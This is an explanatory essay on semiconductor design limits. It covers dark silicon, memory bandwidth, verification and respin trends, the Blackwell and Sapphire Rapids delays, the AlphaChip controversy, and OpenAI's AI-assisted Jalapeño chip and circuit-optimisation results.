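Even the transistors that fit on a chip can't all run at once. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI research institute, the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off at all times because of power limits (*Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*). *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) had already estimated how large that fraction would become.

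The researchers combined three models. The first projected transistor speed, voltage and capacitance over five generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm, using ITRS figures and a more cautious alternative. The second used data on 152 real processors to estimate the minimum power and area for a core of a given speed. The third filled a hypothetical chip with such cores and estimated how fast it would run 12 parallel programs from a standard test suite. The researchers limited the cores to a total of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, as on a four-core Intel chip of the time. They added cores until they reached either limit, or until doubling the number of cores made a program less than 10% faster. They counted any area left over as dark.

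Under the projections of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), 21% of the chip's area would be dark, meaning powered off, at 22 nm, and more than half would be dark at 8 nm. The programs would run 7.9 times as fast after five generations, compared with 32 times if their speed doubled every generation. Under the more cautious projections, they would run only 3.7 times as fast.

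Software, as well as heat, limits how many transistors a chip can use. If 5% of a program's work has to run in sequence, 64 cores speed it up about 15-fold, and no number of cores can speed it up more than 20-fold. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold. Much of the area they counted as dark was therefore idle because the programs could not use more cores. This is a broader meaning of "dark" than the one Esmaeilzadeh gave in the interview.

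The result also depends on the task. For ray tracing, a graphics method that calculates many light rays independently, the same model gave a design with 4,864 cores at 8 nm that left only 8% of the area dark. The arithmetic in AI models can be divided among cores about as easily, so the average for the 12 programs is a poor guide to how much of an AI chip would be dark.

Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, disputed that limited power forces designers to switch some cores off. Designers can instead run all the cores at a lower clock speed. This keeps every core on, but the power limit still reduces how much work each core does per second.

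Chip companies later relaxed the power limit as well. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor, can draw about 1,000 watts, eight times the study's power budget for its cores. Data centres can remove that much heat with stronger fans or liquid cooling, but a phone can't. Chan and colleagues projected that a phone chip would need 9.1 watts for gaming by 2028, but the usual peak limit was under 4 watts.

### The memory bandwidth limit

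An arithmetic circuit also needs data. A processor can read its nearest cache, a small memory on the chip, in about 3 clock cycles, while the model of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues allows 426 cycles for a trip to main memory. Running other tasks during the wait can hide this delay. Bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory delivers per second, sets a stricter limit:

instructions per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes fetched per instruction

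Suppose 30% of instructions need data, 10% of those miss the cache, and each miss fetches 64 bytes. The average instruction then needs 1.92 bytes from memory. At the study's bandwidth of 200 billion bytes per second, the chip can complete at most 104 billion instructions per second. About 33 cores at 3.2 GHz, each finishing one instruction per cycle, reach that limit, so adding more cores does not make the chip faster.

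For the study's test programs, bandwidth mattered less than this example suggests. When the researchers gave a graphics-style chip up to five times the bandwidth, 10 of the 12 programs gained no more than a factor of two, because power or a lack of parallel work held them back. AI chips have far more arithmetic circuits to feed. The number of operations they can perform for each byte they read follows from Nvidia's specifications for the B200 and its successor, Rubin:

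| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Bytes from memory per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 quadrillion | 8 trillion | 280 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 quadrillion | 8 trillion | 1,125 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 50 quadrillion | 22 trillion | 2,270 |

Rubin's figure is for running a trained model. For training, Nvidia gives 35 quadrillion operations per second, or about 1,590 per byte.

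A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and perform about two operations with each. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip performs only about 4 operations per byte it reads. A B200 serving one user therefore uses less than 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity, and Rubin less than 0.2%. To use the full capacity, the operator has to process tokens for about 280 users on a B200, or 570 on Rubin, each time the chip reads the weights. These user counts are optimistic, because the chip also has to read separate data for each user's conversation.

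Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate tokens for a single user. A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights fills 50 billion bytes, which a B200 can read 160 times a second and Rubin 440 times. The user therefore gets at most 2.75 times as many tokens per second from Rubin, although it can do 5.6 times as much arithmetic. Training comes much closer to the full 5.6-fold gain because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once and can reuse each weight it has read. More high-bandwidth memory would help the single user, but it is in short supply.

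### How designers kept performance rising

Performance kept improving because designers found other uses for the transistors. With many cores, they can trade clock speed for lower voltage. Suppose two cores at half speed replace one at full speed, and the slower clock allows the voltage to fall from 1.0 to 0.8 volts. The pair uses 2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64 times the power for the same work. The saving disappears if the program can't keep both cores busy, so programmers have to divide the work between them.

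A specialised circuit can use less energy than a general-purpose core because it largely avoids fetching and decoding instructions, which take much of the core's energy. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that reformulating a task so that it needs less computation can change its power use by orders of magnitude. Specialised circuits also make dark silicon useful. In the phone chip that Chan and colleagues modelled, the graphics cores are off during a voice call and fully active in a game. The chip can therefore include an efficient circuit for each activity without ever having to run all of them at full activity at once.

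Low-precision arithmetic reduces the work in each operation. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by long multiplication takes 256 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. The B200 performs four times as many operations per second in 4-bit format as in 16-bit format, and each byte from memory carries four times as many numbers. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so engineers have to rescale groups of numbers to fit that range, then check that the model's answers haven't become worse.

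All of these methods move work from the factory to designers and programmers. Each specialised circuit requires new logic, which engineers were already struggling to design fast enough. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2005 that no design tools supported this kind of specialisation, because it requires knowledge of the particular task. Architects must also choose the circuits years before volume production, and a circuit may get little use if programmers have moved to a different method by then.

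## Finding errors before and after a chip is made

Engineers have to check each specialised circuit they add to a chip and how it behaves alongside everything around it. Verification takes 49% of project time on average, according to the 2026 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group. For a design that takes 18 months to two years to reach tape-out, that is roughly nine months to a year.

### Why checking grows faster than designing

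A digital circuit keeps its current state in storage bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. Every added bit doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with n storage bits has

number of states = 2ⁿ

The table shows how long it would take to visit every state once at a billion tests a second.

| Storage bits | States | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
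| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

Eight 32-bit registers hold 256 bits, and a processor core has far more storage than that. Inputs multiply the number of cases to test, because a circuit in the same state may respond differently to different inputs. With 32 input bits, even a circuit with 10 bits of state has 2⁴² combinations, which take 73 minutes to test at a billion per second. Faster testing helps very little, because a billion testers working in parallel would cover only 30 more bits in the same time.

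Going from 32 storage bits to 64 roughly doubles the design work, or adds almost none if the engineer copies the first half. But testing every combination of those bits, at a billion per second, would take 585 years instead of four seconds.

These numbers overstate the practical difficulty. A circuit can never reach many of its possible states, and a typical fault shows up in many of the rest. Engineers therefore check the situations most likely to go wrong, but their number also grows faster than the design. Ten blocks form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, while the 150 or so reused blocks on an advanced chip of 2016 form about 11,000. Most of these pairs never exchange data directly, but many share memory, power or a clock signal.

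This helps explain why demand for verification engineers has grown more than twice as fast as demand for designers since 2007.

### What each method can miss

Most verification starts with simulation, in which software calculates what the RTL code would do on each clock cycle. Engineers measure its progress by code coverage, the share of the code that has run at least once, and functional coverage, the share of a hand-written list of situations that has occurred. Large chip companies usually require 100% code coverage and at least 98% functional coverage before tape-out, according to *Day 14 · Advanced Verification & Road Ahead*, a University of Central Florida lecture by Borowczak.

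A design can meet both targets and still have a serious fault. Suppose a queue holds up to 16 messages, with one line of code to add a message and another to remove one. A test that fills the queue and then empties it runs both lines, which gives 100% code coverage. But the test misses a fault that loses a message only when the queue is full and one message arrives in the same cycle as another leaves. Functional coverage helps only if an engineer thought to list that case.

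Testing with random inputs can reach cases that nobody listed, but rare cases may take too long to appear. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to about one in 9 billion random divisions, because a lookup table lacked a few entries. A simulation of a million random divisions would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of exposing the fault. Intel took a charge of $475 million, mainly to replace the chips.

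Hardware emulation makes much longer tests possible. *Siemens and Arm Verify Arm AGI CPU for Next-Generation Agentic AI Infrastructure* (Cox, 2026) reports that Arm used several Siemens emulators to test its AGI CPU, a data-centre processor, as a complete system before tape-out. Prototypes built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, run faster than emulators. In an April 2026 press release, Siemens said that its FPGA prototype had run tens of trillions of cycles of an Nvidia design within a few days. Siemens sells the prototype, so it has a reason to play down the alternatives.

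| Method | Clock cycles in a practical run | Time on a finished 2 GHz chip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and emulation | Millions to a few billion | Milliseconds to a few seconds |
| FPGA prototype | Tens of trillions | A few hours |
| First manufactured sample | 173 trillion a day | One day |

Even the longest of these runs before manufacturing covers less than a day of one chip's operation. A customer's 100,000 chips would together run ten trillion cycles in a twentieth of a second. Emulators and prototypes also reproduce only the chip's logic, so engineers have to use separate tools to estimate whether a wire on the real chip will be too slow or a voltage will sag.

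Formal proof avoids the problem of running time. Suppose three processor cores share a connection to memory, and a small circuit, the arbiter, decides which may use it. Engineers want to prove the rule that the arbiter never admits two cores at once. Proof software first checks that the rule holds when the chip starts. It then considers every state in which at most one core has access, and looks for inputs that would give two cores access one cycle later. If no such inputs exist, the rule holds in the first cycle, therefore in the second, and so on for as long as the chip runs. The software can do this by logic, without checking each state individually.

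If the software does find such inputs, they may start from a state that the real circuit can never reach. The engineer then has to prove an additional rule that excludes the state. This gets harder as the block grows, so teams mostly reserve proof for control circuits and arithmetic units. A proof also covers only the rules that someone wrote, so an arbiter that never gives any core access would still satisfy the rule in this example.

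Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal proof and other advanced methods had fewer respins in the 2024 survey. This doesn't prove that the methods reduced respins, because teams that use them may also be more experienced.

The first manufactured samples run at full speed with real voltages, heat and software, so they can expose faults that every earlier method missed. But engineers can see only a small part of what happens inside a sample, whereas a simulator can record every signal. A fault that appears once a week may take many attempts to reproduce. A handful of samples is also weak evidence of how many chips will work in volume production.

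Some faults arise only when blocks interact. Siemens EDA points out that a product can fail under real conditions even if every block is correct, coverage is complete, every proof has succeeded and the software starts on an emulator. For instance, two blocks might each stay within their power limits but pull the voltage down when both start work in the same microsecond. If different teams tested the blocks, perhaps nobody tried starting them together.

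### What the industry surveys found

For about two decades, roughly 30% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, which covers the 2022 survey. The share has since fallen in every edition of the survey. The 2020 figures below come from Siemens (2021), and the 2024 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
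|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

Delays increased much less than respins did. In 2024, 25% of projects were on schedule but only 14% succeeded with their first silicon, so at least 11% must have stayed on schedule despite a respin, assuming that participants counted the schedule through to production. The low rate of first-silicon success is partly a choice, because some companies evidently plan for respins. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which sells design tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers allow for as many as four.

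Logic and functional errors have consistently been the most common cause of respins. Other causes have changed over time, and one respin can have several:

- In 2020, 41% of participants blamed the tuning of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of 0s and 1s, as Semiconductor Engineering reported. Safety features accounted for 11% and security features for 10%.
- In 2022 the analog problem returned, and Siemens found it on nearly all process nodes. Only about 16% of the cases were at 7 nm or below. Nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates had respins for this reason.
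- In 2024 yield, reliability, safety and security problems became more common, according to Clarke.
- In 2026 participants also named firmware, power, clocking and timing, as Siemens reported.

The 2022 survey found that design mistakes were the main source of logic errors and were becoming more common. Participants also complained of specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. Verification can't fully solve this problem, because a chip may match its specification and still do the wrong thing.

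### How far to trust the 5% figure

Of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question, the 5% figure represents 16 people and has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Even if only 150 people answered in 2024, when the figure was 14.4%, random variation would very rarely produce such a large drop. But this calculation assumes random samples, and the way Siemens found participants is the main weakness of the comparison.

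Until 2022 the organisers recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site. From 2024 they used a company that supplies survey participants, and they screened participants for relevant experience, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. That document advises against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent, so the fall from 32% to 5% may partly reflect the new recruitment method. Some 2024 questions also had many missing answers, while in 2026 no question had more than about 10% missing.

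Siemens' documents disagree on when the change happened. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample of 597 people came from several industry lists. If so, the change happened between 2024 and 2026, and even the last two surveys aren't directly comparable. The methodology document is probably more reliable, because Siemens wrote it specifically to explain the change.

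Sampling has distorted this survey series before. While preparing the next edition after 2010, Siemens found that the 2010 responses were dominated by one list of people working on unusually advanced projects.

Processor and AI accelerator projects, which were heavily represented in 2026 and may be especially hard to get right, would have to be a very large part of the sample to explain the drop. Even if no accelerator project ever succeeded first time and other projects did equally well in both years, the share of other projects would have to fall by about two-thirds, say from 75% of the sample to 26%. Design size alone doesn't explain the drop well either, because smaller designs were less likely to succeed first time in the 2014 and 2016 surveys, according to Siemens.

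Siemens also benefits from alarming results. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that an executive called the 2024 decline "astonishing and shocking" while presenting the company's new verification software. The software uses AI, which 82.8% of the 2026 participants already used in verification beyond trials. Siemens did try to limit bias by leaving its account teams' customer list out of the 2024 sample and paying Wilson to carry out the survey.

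FPGA projects provide a partial check. Engineers load these designs into existing chips, so there are no new masks or wafers that could go wrong. Even so, Siemens reported that 98% of FPGA participants in 2026 had at least one significant bug reach production, and that the problem had become more common. More difficult manufacturing can't explain those bugs. However, both groups were recruited the same way, so the check is not independent.

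The decline between 2024 and 2026 is probably real, but 5% may be well below the rate for the whole industry. The survey is even less informative about causes. In September 2026 Foster rejected single explanations such as larger designs, tight schedules or too few engineers, and wrote that the data do not establish that any one factor lowered the success rate.

In 2025, Foster had put more emphasis on inexperience. Car makers, cloud companies and consumer brands now design their own chips, and Foster argued in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that many of them underestimate verification at the start. Matt Graham of Cadence, another tool maker, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people.

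In Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, editor Brian Bailey argued that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the decline. He suspected that demand for AI was pushing companies to rush, but acknowledged that they might have been cutting costs during a slowdown. All of these explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

### Blackwell and Sapphire Rapids

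Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor shows that a chip can work correctly and still need a revision. *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that Nvidia presented the chip in March 2024 and planned to ship it in the second quarter. Nvidia's fiscal second quarter ran from late April to late July, and by its end the company had shipped only samples.

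In early August, news reports said technical problems would delay Blackwell by three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. On August 28 the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed that Nvidia had changed a mask to improve the yield. Volume production would start in the fiscal fourth quarter, which began in late October, as The Next Platform (2024) reported. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip's functions had needed no changes, according to Quartz. In October Huang said a design flaw had kept the yield low and the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault".

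A low yield can justify changing a chip design that works. Suppose a wafer holds 60 chips. At a 60% yield, the fab gets 36 good ones, but at 30% it gets 18 and has to process twice as many wafers for the same order. Simulating the RTL wouldn't reveal the low yield, because the logic is correct. TSMC found the Blackwell flaw only late in production, according to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*.

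The delay was probably about three months. According to one of the August reports, the first Blackwell design had slipped from the third quarter to the fourth. Nvidia could argue that it was barely late, since it had also promised shipments in the second half of the year, and Fortune (2024) described the new date as the back end of that range. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter, so even a one-quarter delay affected a lot of hardware. Continued sales of its older Hopper chips made up for some of the loss.

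Besides the flaw, Blackwell faced the risk that some of its chips would be late. A Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, which all had to enter production at the same time, Huang said in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. If each type independently had an 80% chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven were.

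Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had a longer delay. In June 2021 Intel moved the start of production from the end of that year to the first quarter of 2022, saying it needed more time for validation. Some customers received chips in 2022, but the general launch came only in January 2023, about a year after the original production date. In August 2022 the hardware site Igor's Lab listed twelve versions of the chip, from A0 to E5. Intel normally changes the letter when it revises a chip extensively, down to the transistors, and the number when it makes smaller changes, usually to the wiring.

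Intel had combined four dies in one package with new types of memory, new connections and several specialised accelerators. Engineers had to test all of these together, and a fault in one could hide other faults until they had a corrected version to test. Respins caused only part of the delay, because customers also had to test the chip in their own servers.

### Why a hardware error costs months

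A programmer who finds a mistake in a web service can change the code, run automated tests and send the new version to every server within hours. If the change makes things worse, the programmer can restore the old version just as quickly.

A chip team also starts by reproducing the fault and correcting the design. It then has to repeat the affected verification, layout and sign-off, and order new masks. Making, packaging and testing the new samples takes another four to seven months, and correcting another mistake during that time means restarting part of the process.

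A fab can save time on some corrections by holding back wafers whose transistors are finished but whose wiring is not. If a correction affects only the wiring, those wafers can be used without repeating the earlier steps. Designers often scatter unused gates across the chip so that a later wiring change can connect them. Such a change also requires replacing only some of the masks in the full set.

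A firmware update can sometimes avoid a respin, but the chip usually loses some capability. In 2014 Intel found a fault in a Haswell processor feature that helped several cores work on shared data, and released an update that switched the feature off. The processors remained usable, but programs written for the feature lost its benefit.

For a successful product, lost time can cost more than the masks. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a vice president of the chip company Marvell put the cost of such delays at hundreds of millions of dollars. Delays also give competitors time to improve their chips. If transistor counts double every two years, competing chips can gain 33% more transistors during two respins of five months each.

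It can still make sense to tape out a chip that probably has faults. If a respin takes five months, another month of checking must lower the chance of a respin by more than 20 percentage points to save time on average. Near the end of a project, the remaining faults are rare and another month of simulation may find very few, while a manufactured chip runs more cycles in a day than the whole project has simulated. A company that can afford several sets of masks may therefore finish sooner by manufacturing early and planning for a second version, but a start-up with money for only one set has to keep checking.

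## What AI changes in chip design

A custom AI chip takes roughly two years to design, according to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (2026), and then typically works in a data centre for about five years. The AI models it has to run change much faster. In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers used its o3-mini model to help design Jalapeño, the company's first chip. By November 2026, OpenAI had moved on several model generations, to GPT-6.2 Astra, but was still preparing to deploy the chip.

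Suppose a company releases a new generation of models every six months, and its chip takes 24 months to go from the first RTL code to tape-out and another 12 to reach a data centre. Six generations appear before the chip enters service, and ten more appear during its five years of service. If the design time is cut to nine months, only three or four generations appear before the chip enters service. Architects then don't have to predict as far ahead, although ten generations still appear while the chip is in service.

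Flexible hardware is another way to cope with changing models. Shan, Xie and Nanos note in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that the balance between reading prompts, reusing stored data and writing answers has shifted as models moved from recalling facts to reasoning and then to working as agents. A company that buys separate chips for reading and writing can end up with too many of one kind. OpenAI used the same chip for both jobs and accepted some loss of theoretical efficiency.

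### Google's AlphaChip

Google was an early and prominent adopter of AI for laying out its own chips. Its system, later named AlphaChip, works on floorplanning, an early part of physical layout. One section of a processor may contain hundreds of memory arrays and millions of logic cells, and a badly placed array lengthens many wires. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that AlphaChip places such blocks but does not invent the design or its architecture.

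AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. A neural network reads the list of components and their connections, then places the memory arrays on a grid one at a time. A conventional algorithm fills in the logic cells, and the program scores the finished layout:

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The score for a layout includes congestion, which measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density, which measures how crowded the cells are. Engineers choose the weights for these terms, λ and γ. Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to better scores. A network that has already trained on other blocks needs fewer attempts on a new one. The score is quick to calculate but only approximates power, speed and area, which engineers can measure properly only after a much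 longer layout run.

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their reinforcement learning method took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. Andrew Kahng welcomed the result in the same journal, but two years later his group at UC San Diego published a test with much less favourable results. The group rebuilt missing parts of Google's public code and compared the method with human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Reinforcement learning usually lost to simulated annealing and to the commercial tool. Floorplans with better scores also often did not lead to better finished layouts.

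Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued in 2023 that Google had compared its method with weak alternatives and withheld details that others needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google in 2024 that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped too soon. They also said that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The objection about earlier blocks is serious because learning from them was central to the method, but Google had not yet released a pre-trained network when Kahng's group ran its tests. *Nature* let the paper stand and published an addendum.

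Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip has produced "superhuman" layouts for three generations of TPUs, Google's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Their use in production is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that AlphaChip's reinforcement learning beats the best conventional software, because outsiders can't run both on Google's confidential designs. Beating human engineers doesn't show this either, since Markov points out that ordinary placement algorithms now do so routinely. Google has published little detail about AlphaChip's progress since 2024.

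### The Jalapeño timeline

OpenAI used AI in far more of the design process, and its chip, Jalapeño, has been made. It is an inference chip, meant for running trained models rather than training new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, a company that turns other firms' designs into manufacturable chips. The two companies had already worked together for over 18 months when they announced their agreement in October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported.

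The dates below come from several accounts. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the timeline OpenAI showed at the Hot Chips conference. OpenAI (2026) had announced the Jalapeño chip two months earlier, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives a reported date for its successor.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
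| Mid-2024 | Design work and hiring begin | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code | Nine months before tape-out |
| 2025 | RTL freeze | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First chips come online | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | Samples run AI models at the planned clock speed and power | OpenAI |
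| August 2026 | Second version in the fab | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Production increases, mostly late in the year | Shan and colleagues |
| 2028 | Next chip reportedly due | HotHardware |

Some published dates conflict with these. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the work started in November 2025. Tape-out nine months later would fall in August 2026, after OpenAI had shown working samples, so November 2025 is probably the date of tape-out. OpenAI's conference timeline also had its coding agent, Codex, running in early 2026, but Ho said the chips first came online in May, which fits the three months of laboratory work that Shan and colleagues counted by late August.

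### What the nine months include

Ho counts nine months from the first RTL code to tape-out, a stage that had usually taken 18 to 24 months. In its announcement, OpenAI described the nine months once as running from "initial design" to tape-out and once as running "from design to production", although volume production had not begun. HotHardware compared the nine months with the two to three years a chip usually takes from concept to tape-out.

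That last comparison uses different starting points. Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for an advanced AI chip, so on that basis OpenAI was only two to eight months faster. The difference is nine to 15 months if OpenAI's time is counted from the first RTL code.

The work after tape-out shows no comparable time saving. Jalapeño's first chips came online about six months after tape-out, and the first deployment is planned for about 13 months after tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño. By late August 2026, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño, according to Shan and colleagues.

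OpenAI is also making a second version of the chip, called B0, which delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, A0. Tom's Hardware considered the gain large enough to suggest design oversights in A0. Since A0 ran at its planned clock speed and power, B0 may be more an improvement than a repair. But if only B0 enters volume production, Jalapeño's first version will not have been good enough. In the 2026 Siemens survey, the first version was good enough in only 5% of custom-chip projects. The nine months also exclude the work on B0.

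On 1 December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre leased from SB Energy. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its article *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so 300 megawatts could power at most about 430,000 of them. The real number would be lower because servers, networks and cooling also need power.

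### How much of the speed came from AI

According to Futurum Group's account of a Synopsys event, Ho said OpenAI's engineers left hundreds of AI agents running overnight to work on verification, timing and chip area. The agents read the tools' logs, looked for the cause of a problem, changed the settings and tried again. The tools run no faster this way, but they spend less time idle between runs. If a run takes six hours, an engineer who checks the result each morning gets one attempt a day, while an agent that responds immediately gets four.

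Faster attempts also let the team change the design later in the process. OpenAI accepted major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, according to ServeTheHome. It used an internal AI model and XLS, a language for describing circuits at a higher level than ordinary RTL. For sign-off, the team relied on standard tools from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and Ho said there was no real alternative.

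Factors other than AI also contributed to the speed. The architects avoided 3D stacking, which places one die on top of another, and co-packaged optics, which brings optical connections into the chip's package. Both can improve a chip but were still complex and new. Tom's Hardware noted in June 2026 that Broadcom also saves time by reusing its logic in different customers' chips. Ho said that OpenAI started without any existing code, but Broadcom could still have reused its own logic. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging methods that such chips need.

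Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so it is impossible to say how many months each of these factors saved. Much of the RTL work was done in 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models could save considerably more time if AI was already responsible for most of the saving, but they may add less than the headline suggests if it came mainly from an experienced team, a simpler design and Broadcom. Ho expects AI to speed up the design of later chips as well, but would not promise nine months for a more complicated one.

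Jalapeño performed well despite its short schedule. OpenAI reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that, in tests with three open-weight models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched these tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run their full set of benchmarks. They consider Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell because Rubin and Jalapeño both use the latest high-bandwidth memory. Compared with the published Rubin results, Jalapeño did more work per watt and about the same amount per dollar.

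Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, which people chose. Jalapeño can perform about 870 four-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory. Rubin can perform about 1,590, based on the 17.5 quadrillion operations per second that Shan and colleagues give for each of its two compute dies. Less of Jalapeño's arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle when a model generates an answer one token at a time.

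### Smaller circuits for Jalapeño and AMD

AI also improved parts of the Jalapeño chip, though this did not necessarily save time. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in its matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says tests on manufactured chips confirmed the optimisations.

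The gains are smaller when measured over more of the chip. At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement in a 16-bit multiplier over a human baseline, but the whole matrix unit shrank by only 10%. If the matrix units filled 30% of the die and the vector units 20%, shrinking them by 10% and 13% respectively would free 5.6% of the die. OpenAI's August figure for the vector unit was 8% rather than 13%, perhaps because it used a different baseline or counted fewer changes.

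AMD has used OpenAI's models in the same way. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics processor (GPU), over versions that engineers had already heavily optimised. It also reports single-digit gains on important blocks of AMD's next flagship general-purpose processor. AMD has included some of the GPU changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and saved others for later versions.

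For example, a circuit that calculates a × b + a × c needs two multipliers and an adder, but rewriting the calculation as a × (b + c) removes one multiplier. Both versions give the same answer for whole numbers if the circuit has enough bits. Rounding can make the answers differ for numbers with a decimal point, so the change might not be safe. The model used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite preserved a block's behaviour and to compare power, speed and area.

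This task suits AI because the original block defines the right answer, so software can reject bad attempts without an engineer's help. A request for the best possible AI chip, by contrast, has no clear answer until someone defines "best", a problem Markov raised with Tom's Hardware. Without that definition, engineers may spend their time correcting one unwanted result after another. However, an exact comparison with the original block cannot reveal errors in the original.

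OpenAI describes the GPU work as about a year of progress in less than five months, which means AMD's circuits improved at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. AMD will not necessarily launch the GPU seven months early, because it could use the gain to make a better chip and keep the launch date. The 14% improvement is also the best result, not an average, and OpenAI does not explain how it combines power, performance and area into one percentage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* says it is unclear whether AMD's engineers had an ordinary GPT model or a special version. Measurements on finished AMD chips would be much stronger evidence.

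### OpenAI's test on two processor cores

Production designs are confidential, so OpenAI also tested successive models on two open-source processor cores. PicoRV32 is a compact core for FPGAs, and Ibex is the processor inside a security chip called OpenTitan. Both are complete cores, though far smaller than an AI chip.

In the first task, a model received a core's existing RTL code and had to increase the number of instructions it could complete per second:

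instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock frequency

Suppose a core completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 1 GHz, or 500 million instructions per second. If a change raises instructions per cycle by 20%, to 0.6, but slows the clock to 0.9 GHz, the core completes 540 million per second, a gain of only 8%. Measuring both instructions per cycle and clock speed stops a model from improving one at the expense of the other.

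OpenAI checked each design's outputs in simulation, then ran programs that the model had not seen. It estimated the highest clock frequency with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed a check or used more than 16 times the original area. The best design for each core scored 1.0, and OpenAI averaged the scores over all runs, including the zeros.

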